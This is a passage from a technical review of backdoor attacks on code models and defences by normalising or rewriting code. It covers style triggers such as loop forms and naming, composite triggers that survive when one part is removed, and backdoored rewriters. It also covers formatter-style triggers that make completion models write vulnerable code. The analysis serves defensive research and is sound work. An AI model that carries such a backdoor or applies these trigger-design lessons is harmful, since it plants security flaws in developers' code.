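The reported drop in accuracy would be consistent with applying a rule to the inputs of a backdoored model, especially if only a minority of functions have a `for` loop. Ye and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to "proliferating the triggers", which also fits this case. But the harm would then appear in the model's answers to clean functions. The attack's success rate on functions that already carry the trigger should hardly change, unless the defender's tool converts loops that the attacker's tool missed.

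The test set contains only about 2,730 functions, so a single failure would give 99.96 per cent. The 99.98 per cent reported at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent must therefore be an average over several runs or come from other test data, but Ye and colleagues mention neither in describing this test.

The claim that imposing the trigger on the training data strengthens the attack depends on these numbers, and the prevalence experiment suggests the opposite. Installing the trigger in a backdoored model's inputs is dangerous whatever the numbers are.

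### The unrelated pattern was related

The result for the `while` loop is also puzzling. A `for` loop with an empty header is still a `for` loop, so a rule that turns every `for` into a `while` should rewrite it. Ye and colleagues describe such a rule as replacing any `for` structure with a `while` structure. However, they treat the `while` loop as a pattern of another type, because their catalogue separates the choice between `for` and `while` from the choice of `for` header.

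Attack success nevertheless remained at 88.95 per cent, compared with 89.09 per cent without the defence. Perhaps the tool recognised only loops with a complete header and left the empty ones alone. It might also have changed the keyword and kept the unusual arrangement of the loop:

```c
/* from a standard header */
i = 0;
while (i < n) { work(i); i++; }

/* from an empty header */
i = 0;
while (1) { if (i >= n) break; work(i); i++; }
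```

Both versions are now `while` loops, but they still differ in where they test the exit condition. A model trained on the converted data could learn this difference in place of the original trigger. A thorough normaliser would also have to move the test into the loop's condition, which is harder than changing a keyword.

At all three poisoning rates, success and accuracy are within 0.2 points of the undefended figures. Retraining a model on altered code would normally cause larger random changes, so these results are weak evidence that the rule had little effect on the data.

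The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a defender imposes a truly unrelated pattern, such as a fixed form of increment. Such a rule should leave the trigger in place, because it never changes that part of the code. The effect of a rule about `while` loops depends on the details of the tool, and a defender can't tell from the pattern's name which code the rule will change.

### What remains after the rival pattern

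The 7.15 per cent that remains with the rival pattern can only be judged against the share of defects that an unpoisoned model misses. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that CodeBERT missed 41.75 per cent of the vulnerable functions on the same benchmark, with an accuracy of 62.81 per cent. In an older reproduction, *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) found a miss rate of 46 per cent and an accuracy of 64 per cent, averaged over three runs. The baseline from Lee and colleagues is higher still, at about 56 per cent.

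Ye and colleagues give no usable figure of their own. Their results for CodeBERT have a dash in place of the clean model's rate. For CodeT5 and StarCoder they list 0.00 per cent, which would mean that neither clean model ever mistook a defective function for a sound one, even though both have an accuracy of only about 61 per cent.

A success rate of 7.15 per cent is therefore far below the ordinary error rate of an unpoisoned CodeBERT. If it were simply the share of defective functions that the defended model missed, the model could reach its accuracy of 63.45 per cent only by calling most sound functions defective. Ye and colleagues state that 54.2 per cent of the functions are defective, which would mean false alarms on about 71 per cent of the sound ones. They may have swapped the two classes in their description, since the 2026 study's error rates imply that only about 46 per cent of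 its test functions were vulnerable. With 46 per cent, the false-alarm rate would still be about 62 per cent, whereas the CodeBERT model in the 2026 study raised false alarms on 33.31 per cent of sound functions.

More likely, the success rate excludes functions that the model already gets wrong without the trigger. This would explain why other undefended results are also very low. With `++i` as the trigger and 1 per cent of the data poisoned, Ye and colleagues report a success rate of 5.98 per cent in one experiment and 28.90 per cent in another on the same task. Several other weak triggers score between 25 and 30 per cent in the second experiment. The two experiments may have counted ordinary errors differently.

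Whichever definition applies, a fall from 89.09 to 7.15 per cent is too large for ordinary errors to explain, so it is good evidence that imposing a rival pattern disables the trigger. The remaining 7.15 per cent may consist entirely of errors that a clean model would make on the same functions, so it doesn't show that part of the backdoor survives. To check, researchers would need to run a clean model on the triggered versions as well as the originals. *Securing Code Understanding* found, for variable names, that normally trained models can react to features of the code that no attacker planted.

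### One trigger, four undefended success rates

The starting point of 89.09 per cent is uncertain. Ye and colleagues report undefended results for the empty header in four experiments, all on defect detection and apparently all with CodeBERT.

| Experiment | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training run of three epochs | 77.36 | not reported | not reported |
| Single and composite triggers | 58.56 | 81.08 | 84.68 |
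| Style unification | 86.32 | 89.09 | 93.72 |
| Composite triggers with a part missing | 74.77 | 80.18 | 60.98 |

At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the figures range from 58.56 to 86.32 per cent. In the last experiment, success drops when the attacker poisons more data, contrary to almost every other result in the paper.

Small test sets probably explain part of the spread. In the comparison of single and composite triggers, the three success rates for the empty header equal 65, 90 and 94 out of 111, so the test probably used 111 functions. At a success rate of 80 per cent, a sample of that size has a standard error of nearly 4 points. A gap of 28 points is much too wide to come from sampling error alone, so different training runs, test functions or definitions of success must also have contributed.

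The unification test cannot have used the same 111 functions in a single run, because one function would then shift the result by 0.9 points, and the reported difference between no defence and the `while` rule is only 0.14 points. The undefended rate varies so much between experiments that comparisons are safest within a single experiment. The drop to 7.15 per cent clearly exceeds this variation, since it is far below all the undefended figures. The rise to 99.23 per cent is less certain, because it is 10 points above its own baseline and the baselines at the same poisoning rate differ by 9 points.

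### Composite triggers with a part missing

If an attacker uses a composite trigger, such as a naming style combined with a form of increment, the defender may have a rule for only one of the two patterns. To study this case, Ye and colleagues trained models on pairs of patterns and then tested them on functions containing only one pattern from the pair.

The test functions in this experiment resemble the output of a normaliser that removed exactly one part of the trigger, although the experiment did not use a normaliser. Among the unification results, this is the closest evidence on normalising inputs before passing them to a model, because the model has already learned the backdoor from complete triggers and only its input changes.

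The table shows five of the nine pairs. Each combines `i=i+1` with another pattern, and the figures are averages over poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

| Pattern combined with `i=i+1` | Both present (%) | Only the other pattern (%) | Only `i=i+1` (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that begin with an underscore | 97.37 | 95.73 | 27.91 |
| Names like `MyName` | 76.83 | 72.66 | 38.03 |
| Names like `myName` | 69.06 | 52.75 | 54.34 |
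| Empty `for` header | 82.65 | 80.82 | 32.04 |
| `do-while` loop | 82.40 | 79.54 | 43.42 |

For the pair with leading underscores, removing the increment pattern lowered the attack success rate only from 97.37 to 95.73 per cent, while removing the underscores lowered it to 27.91 per cent. A defender with a rule for increments but none for names would have had a disruption rate of 100 per cent and stopped almost no attacks.

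The same imbalance appears in eight of the nine pairs. Removing one part lowered attack success by at most 4.17 points on average, while removing the other lowered it by at least 38.60. The exception is the pair with names like `myName`. Removing either part of that pair lowered attack success by about 15 points, and each part alone still worked more than half the time.

These results make sense because every poisoned training example contains both patterns, so either one is enough to predict the attacker's label. Nothing in the data makes the backdoor depend on both, and the model relies mainly on whichever is easier to learn. A composite trigger therefore gives the attacker a backup if a defence removes one pattern. A backdoor that required both parts, like the bimodal trigger in *AKRASIA*, would be easier to disable, because removing either part would be enough.

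Averaging also obscures the effect of the poisoning rate. With the underscores removed, `i=i+1` alone succeeded in 5.58 per cent of cases at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, 27.73 per cent at 5 per cent and 50.42 per cent at 10 per cent. Across the eight lopsided pairs, the weaker half alone succeeded in 49.57 to 74.79 per cent of cases at the 10 per cent rate, so a defender facing heavily poisoned data cannot rely on removing the stronger half.

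This test also lacks a clean model, but the low figure of 5.58 per cent suggests that ordinary errors contribute little. If the same functions and definition apply at each poisoning rate, most of the 50.42 per cent comes from the backdoor.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The percentages suggest that about 375 functions carried the underscore pattern alone and about 119 the increment alone, so the two halves were tested on different code. Some labels also appear to be swapped, because the results for `i=i+1` and `i+=1` with the `do-while` loop are reversed in the earlier comparison of composite triggers. Such mistakes could change individual rows but would not remove the overall imbalance, which appears with all three forms of increment that Ye and colleagues tested.

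A defender who can apply only a few rules should start with consistent renaming, which would remove the leading underscores and all the other naming patterns in the catalogue, at least from names that the program defines. In the experiment, this would have removed the stronger pattern in two of the three pairs that involve names. It would not affect the six pairs that combine an increment with a loop, which need a rule for loops and, under heavy poisoning, a rule for increments as well.

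### Choosing the standard forms

Ye and colleagues consider unification workable in principle but impractical, partly because a defender who doesn't know the trigger might impose it by accident. The prevalence results suggest that the defender could reduce this risk simply by converting each type to its most common form, such as the standard header for loops. An attacker needs a rare pattern, because a common one occurs too often with correct labels to form a reliable backdoor.

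The unification test did not try a standard loop header. Ye and colleagues instead imposed the rival pattern, a header without a condition, which removed the trigger but turned ordinary loops into a form even rarer in The Stack than the trigger. A standard header should remove the trigger equally well and leave most code unchanged. If someone later used the model without the normaliser, less of its input would also differ from the code it was trained on. The prevalence of each form varies between languages and projects, so the defender should measure it on code similar to the training data, preferably code that an attacker could not have influenced.

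The test also imposed only one pattern per run, whereas a practical normaliser would impose one from each of the nine types at once. If every rule worked, it would erase any trigger built from the catalogue, including the composites. Such a tool should need only modest computing time. Ye and colleagues plant their triggers with an automatic rewriter based on syntax trees, and they report that its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. A defender could use the same kind of rewriting to convert rare forms into common ones.

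Writing rules that preserve behaviour is the harder part. A `do-while` loop always runs its body at least once, so it cannot simply become a `for` loop that tests its condition first. An array allocated at run time may have a size that isn't known in advance, so a fixed-size array cannot replace it. `i++` and `++i` are interchangeable as separate statements but not when the surrounding expression uses their value. The rewriter of Ye and colleagues also skips patterns inside C macros, where a change could produce invalid code, so triggers in such places would remain.

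The catalogue is also incomplete. Ye and colleagues name several kinds of variation they did not test, including Python's rarely used `else` clause on loops, functional constructs in otherwise imperative code, and recursion where a simple loop would do. Each would need its own rule. Replacing recursion with a loop is a much larger change than rearranging a header, and no general tool can do it for every program while keeping the code readable.

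## Rewriting the code with a language model

A rule-based normaliser needs a separate rule for every construct it unifies. A language model can be prompted to rewrite a function in a standard style without such rules. In one pass, it can rename variables, drop dead code, reword comments, rearrange loops and turn recursion into iteration. But its output has no fixed canonical form, and the new code is not guaranteed to behave like the old.

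Take the function `count_neg` from earlier, with its fragment `_rb` and its empty loop header. A model could plausibly return either of these invented versions:

```c
/* version 1 */
int count_negatives(const int *values, int length) {
  int count = 0;
  for (int i = 0; i < length; i++) {
    if (values[i] < 0)
      count++;
  }
  return count;
}

/* version 2 */
int count_negatives(const int *values, int length) {
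  int count = 0;
  int i = 0;
  while (1) {
    if (i >= length)
      break;
    if (values[i] < 0)
      count++;
    i++;
  }
  return count;
}
```

Both versions are correct and tidy. If the model samples its output, the same input can produce version 1 on one run and version 2 on another. Even without sampling, the result depends on how the original was written, so n(t(x)) will often differ from n(x). A checker that looks for an empty `for` header would report that the trigger is gone from version 2, although the exit test is still inside the body.

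### Ten models, four kinds of trigger

Ye and colleagues tried this defence with ten language models. For each type of attack, they passed 100 poisoned examples through each model and counted how often the rewriting disrupted the trigger. The table gives these rates as percentages. The means for the three inserted triggers are calculated from the published figures.

| Rewriting model | AFRAIDOOR | Identifier fragment | Dead code | Style triggers |
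|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 92 | 78 | 98 | 49.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95 | 93 | 99 | 63.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 54.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97 | 96 | 93 | 71.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97 | 93 | 100 | 48.17 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99 | 99 | 100 | 65.17 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66.17 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 99 | 100 | 74.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94 | 96 | 96 | 76.67 |
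| Mean | 97.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 63.45 |

Language models almost always changed the inserted triggers, including AFRAIDOOR's names, but left more than a third of the style triggers in place. A likely reason is that a useless statement or an odd name looks like something to clean up, whereas `i=i+1` is valid code that has no obvious need for change.

Ye and colleagues call Qwen2.5 14B "the most effective defense", citing its rate of 48.17 per cent. But in their own table it is the least effective of the ten models against style triggers, and Llama 3 70B is the most effective. They are right that size is a poor guide to effectiveness, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat all the larger Qwen2.5 models.

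The figures for style triggers aren't all whole percentages, so they can't come from 100 examples. All ten are multiples of one-sixth of a per cent, so the column probably averages six triggers with 100 examples each. An average may hide large differences between triggers, and an attacker can try several and keep the one that survives best. The relevant figure against such an attacker is the lowest of the six, which Ye and colleagues don't report.

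All ten models date from 2024 or January 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models. A newer model might more reliably follow an instruction to standardise every loop, so the 63.45 per cent result for these older models does not show the limit of the method.

The disruption rate also does not measure what else the rewriting changed, so a model that always returned an empty function would score 100 per cent. The rate does not show whether rewriting added the trigger to clean code, either.

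### From disruption to attack success

Suppose a backdoored model gives the attacker's answer on a share a of inputs whose trigger survived the rewriting, and on a share b of inputs whose trigger was disrupted. With a disruption rate of d, the attack success rate is

(1 − d) × a + d × b

As an illustration with invented values, suppose a is 95 per cent and b is 5 per cent. At the average disruption rate for style triggers, the success rate is then 0.3655 × 0.95 + 0.6345 × 0.05, or about 38 per cent. At the disruption rate for AFRAIDOOR, it is about 7 per cent. For the success rate to fall below 10 per cent, a rewriter would have to disrupt more than 94 per cent of triggers, and none of the ten models came close to that for style triggers.

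The result depends heavily on b, which Ye and colleagues did not measure in this test. The next table shows the same calculation with b at 50 per cent.

| Disruption rate | Success if b = 5% | Success if b = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 48.17% (Qwen2.5 14B, style) | 52% | 73% |
| 63.45% (mean, style) | 38% | 66% |
| 76.67% (Llama 3 70B, style) | 26% | 60% |
| 97.4% (mean, AFRAIDOOR) | 7% | 51% |

A high b is realistic because composite triggers often still worked with one part missing, and because b can also include ordinary errors in defect detection.

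The formula applies to rewriting the inputs of a model that already has a backdoor. Rewriting the training data works differently, because a model can learn a backdoor from the poisoned examples whose triggers survive. If an attacker poisons 5 per cent of the data and the rewriter disrupts 63.45 per cent of the triggers, about 1.8 per cent of the examples still pair an intact trigger with the wrong label. In defect detection, style triggers worked most of the time at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, so a rewriter that disrupts nearly two-thirds of the triggers may prevent much less than two-thirds of the attacks.

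### Tests that measured attack success

In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured what a backdoored model does after a language model rewrites its input. The backdoored model turns an English specification for a hardware circuit into Verilog, a language for describing chips. When triggered, it adds two lines that secretly copy the circuit's input into an extra register, which an unpoisoned model would be very unlikely to do by accident.

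GPT-5 paraphrased each specification before the backdoored model read it. The table shows attack success averaged over three code models, on benchmarks of 156 and 56 tasks.

| Trigger in the specification | VerilogEval, without → with paraphrase (%) | ResBench, without → with paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The token "cf", inserted three times | 90.2 → 12.4 | 95.2 → 2.4 |
| The sentence "Make sure the code is correct." | 89.1 → 10.0 | 89.9 → 1.8 |
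| The word "security" before "Verilog module" | 88.2 → 49.4 | 93.5 → 35.7 |

As in the ten-model test, the rewriter dealt well with insertions that look out of place but poorly with a trigger that blends in. According to Yang, Hu and colleagues, GPT-5 may replace "security" with "secure" or "safe", and some code models respond to the synonym too. Qwen2.5-Coder still produced the malicious lines in 60.71 per cent of the ResBench tasks. A check for the original word would have counted many of these triggers as disrupted. The researchers may have made the problem worse by instructing GPT-5 to assume the prompt was unsafe and turn it into a "safe" one, which encourages the use of such synonyms.

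Translating the specifications into Chinese and back, again with GPT-5, worked less well. Average attack success remained at 68.6 per cent on VerilogEval and about 48 per cent on ResBench.

Yang, Hu and colleagues propose a defence that compares the model's predictions for the full specification with its predictions for a version stripped down to what the circuit must do. Where the two differ, the defence relies more on the predictions for the stripped version. This reduced average attack success to 2.16 and 1.39 per cent. The idea doesn't carry over easily to style triggers in code, because a specification can omit the word "security" but a loop has to be written in some form.

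The closest evidence on rewriting code before training comes from ordinary text. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, fine-tuned four language models on poisoned data so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests. Without a defence, five attacks succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time on average. Paraphrasing the data before training lowered this to 41.0 per cent. Their best method, which also gives the rewriter several harmless examples similar to the text being rewritten, lowered it to 30.7 per cent. The rewriting was meant to remove harmful content as well as triggers, so the figures may overstate how well neutral restyling would work.

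### Time and compute

Ye and colleagues consider language-model rewriting too slow and expensive to use routinely on collections of a million examples, but they give no measurements. Halloran and Bhatt timed a much smaller job. Fine-tuning and testing an 8-billion-parameter model took 4.68 minutes without a defence and 6.48 minutes with their best method, an increase of 38.5 per cent. Rewriting accounted for 1.13 minutes of the increase, and most of the rest came from slower training on the rewritten data. They used a small rewriter, and a large commercial model would cost more per example. Still, a developer has to rewrite a training set only once, so the expense may be acceptable for a fine-tuning set even if it isn't for a huge collection.

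Rewriting inputs to a deployed model is harder. Code completion has to respond while the programmer is typing, and the rewriter would first have to generate a new version of the surrounding code. The completion would also use the rewriter's names, such as `values` and `length`, in a file that still uses `v_rb` and `n`. A rule-based renamer can record its changes and reverse them, but with a language model the developer has to reconstruct that record. Classification avoids the naming problem because it returns only a label.

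### Changed behaviour

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six language models to simplify Python programs or make them faster. They told each model to return the code unchanged if it could not improve it safely. They then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and counted a rewrite as faulty if any output differed.

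Of the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and finished in time, 933 (26 per cent) behaved differently from the original programs. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 18.58 per cent, and Codestral the highest, at 35.14 per cent. The programs' own test suites missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites. Restyling may be safer than optimisation because it is less demanding, but simplification is also less demanding and went wrong about as often as optimisation did.

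Such changes can undermine defect detection. If a function reads one element past the end of an array and the rewriter silently corrects the loop while tidying it, the detector rightly classifies the rewritten function as sound, but the defect is still in the original file. In training data, the same correction leaves a sound function labelled "defective".

A defender could run the original and rewritten code on generated inputs, as Dristi and Dwyer did, and keep the original whenever the two behave differently. This protects behaviour but leaves the trigger in every function where the rewriter failed. It also requires code that can run by itself, which a single function from the Linux kernel usually cannot.

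A second language model could act as the judge instead. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in this role, showing it only the lines that had changed. In one group of 26 rewrites, the model accepted 24 and claimed that the other two changed the program's behaviour, but human reviewers could not confirm either claim. The reviewers faced a similar limit, because behaviour can depend on code outside the changed lines.

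### The rewriter as a new point of attack

A rewriter is itself a model and may have its own backdoor. Tran and colleagues poisoned an openly available code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so that it wrote vulnerable code when triggered. In one case, its score on HumanEval, a standard test of programming ability, fell from 85.4 to 80.0. Someone choosing a rewriter from a public hub could easily mistake this drop for an ordinary difference between models. An attacker can also add a backdoor without changing the model's weights. *AKRASIA* cites a 2026 attack that places the backdoor in the chat template, the text that software wraps around each request to a model.

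Unlike a formatter that checks the syntax tree, a backdoored rewriter could add a vulnerability to code that had none. A defender can reduce this risk by getting the rewriter and the protected model from different suppliers, so that an attacker has to compromise both.

An uncompromised rewriter also has its own style. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) describes earlier work in which a classifier correctly identified which of five language models had written a piece of C code 94.5 per cent of the time. Those models wrote their code from scratch, and rewriting someone else's program may leave weaker traces of the model's style. But if the traces are consistent, an attacker could use them as the trigger, and the defender would then add the trigger to every input by running the rewriter.

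*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes using a language model to rewrite clean training text in a biblical or legal style, which then serves as the trigger. A similar trigger in code would be harder to maintain, because a model's style can change with each new version. These changes also cause problems for the defender, whose old training data and new inputs may no longer match in style after an update.

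### Whether restyling improves performance

Rewriting has these drawbacks, but some evidence suggests that models work better on code in a familiar style. In *Code-SPA*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied debugging, where a model receives a task description, a faulty program and a test that the program fails. They made the programs harder to read, for example by replacing variable names with single letters, breaking the indentation or adding useless print statements.

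Code-SPA first has the debugging model solve the task from scratch and treats the solution as a sample of the model's preferred style. A tool based on the syntax tree then gives the faulty program the same indentation and spacing. The language model adjusts names, comments and redundant statements, then debugs the restyled program. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, for code with three kinds of noise.

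| Debugging model | Noisy code | After a PEP 8 formatter | After Code-SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 63.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 41.5 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9 | 56.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 69.5 | 75.0 |

The formatter, which applies Python's official style guide, helped much less on average. Code-SPA also helped on programs without added noise. For instance, it raised DeepSeek-Coder's score from 68.9 to 75.0 per cent on the original programs, which a different model had written.

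The improvement may not come from the restyling itself. In a further test with Qwen2.5 on MBPP, another set of Python tasks, the full method, in which the model restyles the faulty code using its own solution as a guide, solved 80.4 per cent of tasks. Submitting the model's own solution instead solved 79.4 per cent. Restyling without a reference solution solved 72.8 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for the unchanged faulty code.

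A defender who normalises code for defect detection has no task description from which to generate such a solution, so the gains may not carry over. Wen and colleagues also tested only fairly small models, mostly on artificially degraded code. The free restyling is closest to the defender's situation, and it neither helped nor did much harm.

As a defence, Code-SPA would alter some triggers and miss others. It changes names, comments and redundant statements, where inserted triggers are placed, but its list of style features does not include loop forms or increments. A function with an empty `for` header could keep that header after Code-SPA had given it clear names and even spacing.

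## When the formatter's own output is the trigger

A formatter avoids most of the problems of rewriting code with a language model because it is quick, applies the same rules to every file, and does not change the program's behaviour. But those rules also give its output a style that a model can learn to recognise. In *Poison with Style* (ICML 2026), Tran and colleagues used that style as a trigger. Their completion models write vulnerable code when the developer's file is in the style of one particular formatter.

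### A trigger that the developer supplies

Most backdoor attacks require someone to put the trigger into the model's input. That is hard in code completion, where the input is whatever the developer has written so far. Tran and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who never touches the prompt. The attacker adds a backdoor to an openly available model and publishes it on a hub such as Hugging Face, advertised as secure and good at matching a developer's style. Anyone who installs the model and uses the formatter the attacker chose supplies the trigger by working normally.

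In their example, a developer is building a website with Flask, a Python framework, and her editor formats her files with YAPF. She asks the model to finish the function that handles a sign-up form. Because the file is in YAPF's style, the model returns code that doesn't check the input properly, and an attacker can later use the flaw to bring the site down. A colleague using the same model on unformatted code would usually get a sound function. Schuster and colleagues also relied on features already present in the developer's files, such as a copyright line that identifies one company. A formatter's style is less specific because many unrelated projects share it.

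To see how common such styles are, Tran and colleagues read the contribution guidelines of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub. Of those that contain code and accept contributions, 68 per cent enforce a code style on submitted changes. This figure includes projects that require only a linter, which reports style violations but need not rewrite anything. It also isn't broken down by tool, so it does not measure the share of projects exposed to a backdoor tied to YAPF. In their summary for the conference, Tran and colleagues stress that millions of developers already use editor plugins that format code automatically.

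The model first learns from ordinary code to tell formatting styles apart. It then learns from paired examples to write one kind of vulnerability when the file is in the trigger style and secure code when the file is unformatted.

### How often the backdoor worked

In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues used YAPF as the trigger and poisoned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for each of five vulnerabilities. They took real scripts, removed one function from each, and asked the model to write the missing function. They then checked the completed scripts with CodeQL, which analyses code for security flaws without running it. The table shows the percentage of completions that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable.

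| Vulnerability | Scripts | Poisoned model, YAPF style | Poisoned model, unformatted | Original model, YAPF style | Original model, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input validation | 618 | 90.9 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder) | 441 | 64.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Command injection (running an outsider's system commands) | 220 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
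| Cross-site scripting (running an outsider's script in a web page) | 251 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| SQL injection (altering a database query) | 170 | 35.3 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The original model's figures provide a baseline, which many tests of backdoors in defect detection lack. These figures are so low that the backdoor must account for nearly all the vulnerable code in the YAPF column.

On the scripts Tran and colleagues generated for testing, SQL injection had the lowest success rate on all four models they poisoned, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The weak result for SQL injection is therefore more likely due to the task or the data than to Qwen's safety training, which is their explanation. SQL injection also had the smallest poisoned training set, with 13,638 examples against 18,300 to 32,706 for the others.

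The backdoor is less well hidden than the headline figures suggest. Tran and colleagues report that vulnerable code on unformatted real scripts increased by at most 2.4 points. That is right for input validation, but for cross-site scripting the rate rose from 1.2 to 9.5 per cent. The model poisoned for SQL injection also lost 11.6 points on HumanEval, compared with the drop of less than 5 per cent that the abstract gives for input validation.

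On 1,000 randomly chosen scripts, the trigger produced cross-site scripting flaws in 83.2 per cent of completions and input-validation flaws in 46.8 per cent. Most of these scripts presumably have little to do with web pages, so the model probably reached 83.2 per cent by writing web code where it made no sense, which a developer would notice.

Tran and colleagues also trained models with a fixed phrase as the trigger. On the real scripts, the phrase did as well as layout for input validation, at 90.5 per cent, but reached only 46.3 per cent for command injection and 2.3 per cent for SQL injection. They suggest that the model picks up layout more easily because layout runs through the whole file. An attacker may therefore gain effectiveness by switching from an inserted phrase to layout. In contrast, the loop and naming patterns of Ye and colleagues were less effective than dead code.

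Scanning the finished file for vulnerabilities is also a defence, and it doesn't depend on formatting. A completion counts as a successful attack only if CodeQL finds the flaw, so a developer who ran the same CodeQL queries on the finished file would get a warning about every successful attack. The choice of scanner matters, because on a smaller poisoned model, Meta's CodeShield caught 74.1 per cent of the command injections but none of the vulnerable code for input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting.

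### Five styles compared

Tran and colleagues repeated the attack with five Python styles as the trigger, this time on their generated scripts. Each cell gives the percentage of vulnerable completions, first for files in the trigger style and then for unformatted files.

| Trigger style | Input validation | Path traversal | Command injection | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
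| Black | 88.2 / 8.7 | 85.2 / 13.7 | 84.6 / 48.4 | 88.5 / 43.8 | 56.2 / 30.0 |
| Google | 90.6 / 10.9 | 84.5 / 13.5 | 84.1 / 54.3 | 95.6 / 43.4 | 53.9 / 29.8 |
| Facebook | 93.4 / 10.9 | 85.4 / 13.2 | 80.2 / 48.4 | 95.6 / 43.2 | 53.9 / 29.8 |
| PEP 8 | 90.6 / 11.1 | 84.5 / 13.7 | 84.1 / 52.2 | 93.0 / 42.7 | 50.8 / 29.8 |
| YAPF | 94.9 / 3.2 | 87.6 / 12.8 | 93.0 / 24.4 | 94.1 / 17.7 | 67.2 / 25.3 |

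Averaged over the five vulnerabilities, the backdoored model's rate of vulnerable code is 71 points higher in formatted files than in unformatted ones when YAPF is the trigger, and 51 to 53 points higher for the other styles. Most of the difference between YAPF and the other styles comes from the unformatted files. With Black as the trigger, the backdoor leaked into unformatted code. The model wrote command injections in 84.6 per cent of Black-formatted files and 48.4 per cent of unformatted ones, while the original model wrote them in 18.1 per cent of unformatted files.

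A likely reason is that a lot of code already resembles Black's output. Black's documentation describes its style as a strict subset of PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which many programmers follow by habit. The generated scripts came from a language model, and language models also tend to write tidy code. A model trained to react to Black's layout therefore has few cues for telling a formatted file from an unformatted one. The results for PEP 8 and for the Google and Facebook styles fit the same explanation.

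It is less clear what made YAPF's style stand out. Tran and colleagues say they used YAPF in its default configuration, but YAPF's documentation lists four predefined styles (pep8, google, yapf and facebook) and gives pep8 as the default. PEP 8 has its own row in the table, with different results, so the trigger may have been the yapf style instead. That style indents by two spaces rather than PEP 8's four and allows 80 characters per line rather than 79, according to Flax's *Add .style.yapf config that matches the Google internal style guide*, a note on a change to a Google software library.

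If this is the style they used, it is distinctive because a two-space indent appears on nearly every line inside a function. The attack would then reach fewer people, since a developer who installs YAPF and changes nothing would get the four-space default. Either way, the attacker faces a trade-off, because a style close to common practice has more users but also leads to more vulnerable code where the trigger is absent, which makes routine tests more likely to expose the backdoor.

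The attack also worked on other models. Averaged over the five vulnerabilities, the gap between YAPF and unformatted files was 73.5 points for Llama 3.3 and 48.6 points for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These averages come from the published table, but the paper's text gives the DeepSeek gap as 62.4 points.

### Formatting a file before the model reads it

A developer who suspects that a completion model has a backdoor might run a formatter on every file just before the model reads it. If the formatter's style happens to be the trigger, this adds the trigger to files that did not have it. Tran and colleagues' results on real scripts measure this harm, although that was not their aim. Their two columns for the poisoned model apparently show the same scripts with and without YAPF, so running YAPF raised the share of completions with missing input validation from 5.8 to 90.9 per cent.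 Ye and colleagues had also reported that imposing the trigger helps the attacker, but they did not make clear why.

A formatter with another style should have the opposite effect. Take this function in a two-space style:

```python
def total(orders, tax_rate):
  net = sum(order.price for order in orders)
  return net * (1 + tax_rate)
```

Black produces the same text from this version as from one with four spaces or eight:

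```python
def total(orders, tax_rate):
    net = sum(order.price for order in orders)
    return net * (1 + tax_rate)
```

The formatter replaces all of the original indentation, so a backdoor that depends on it should not fire. Small residues may remain in longer files. For example, YAPF has a setting that puts a blank line before a nested function, and Black preserves some existing line breaks.

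No published test confirms that switching styles works. *Poison with Style* uses only unformatted code in its non-triggered prompts, so it never tests any of its five styles against another. Tran and colleagues state that the poisoned model should write secure code for files in other styles, but they report no figures for this.

The poisoning stage contrasts only one formatted style, YAPF, with unformatted code, so the model may have learned to react either to YAPF's layout or to tidy formatting in general. If it reacts to tidy formatting in general, converting a YAPF file to Black would leave the backdoor active, and running Black on an unformatted file would activate it. The earlier training stage, in which the model learns to tell five styles apart, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

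A table with the five trigger styles as rows and the same five styles of input as columns would settle the question. Tran and colleagues had the models and formatted scripts to fill it in, and have released their code and data. But no replication of the attack or published reply to it appears to have come out by early October 2026.

### Changed settings and mixed styles

The nearest evidence comes from a test in which Tran and colleagues altered the trigger style slightly by changing one to five of YAPF's settings at random and reformatting the test scripts. The model was CodeQwen1.5-7B, much smaller than the one in the main experiments. For input validation, the success rate fell from about 97 to 91 per cent at first and declined further as they changed more settings. They also found that an attacker who anticipates such changes during training can make the backdoor almost insensitive to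 them.

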